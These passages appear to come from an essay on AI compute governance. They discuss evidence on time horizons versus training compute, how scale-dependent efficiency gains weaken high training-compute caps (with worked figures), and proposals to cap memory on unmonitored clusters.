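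Whitfill and colleagues have thin evidence. Within two families of open models, the time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate. This fits their model but would fit others too, and they don't call it decisive. They also assume that the time horizon grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, whereas according to Astral Codex Ten, the trend changed around 2024. A cap on the size of each training run would leave a company free to run as many small experiments as it likes, so Barnett's agreement would restrict research as well.

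Gains that grow with scale do not protect every limit. Suppose someone finds a method that keeps the compute per token at Chinchilla's level for any larger model. It saves nothing at Chinchilla's own budget of 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. With 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of T FLOP now trains a model that would have taken

T²/(5.9 × 10²³) FLOP

by the ordinary method. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer gains a factor of 1.7. Under a limit of 10²⁵ the factor is 17, and under 10²⁷ it is 1,700. The same discovery would barely affect a low limit and would make one near today's largest runs almost useless. Scale-dependent gains help a limit hold only if it lies below the scale at which they become large.

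Memory would still be an obstacle for small clusters. At two bytes each, 10¹⁴ parameters take up 200 terabytes, while Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte. He suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters to counter training spread over many small sites, and the same cap could also catch very large sparse models that need little arithmetic. The cap would have to cover more than the memory on AI chips, since DeepSeek's researchers kept a 100-billion-parameter lookup table in a server's ordinary memory with almost no loss of speed.
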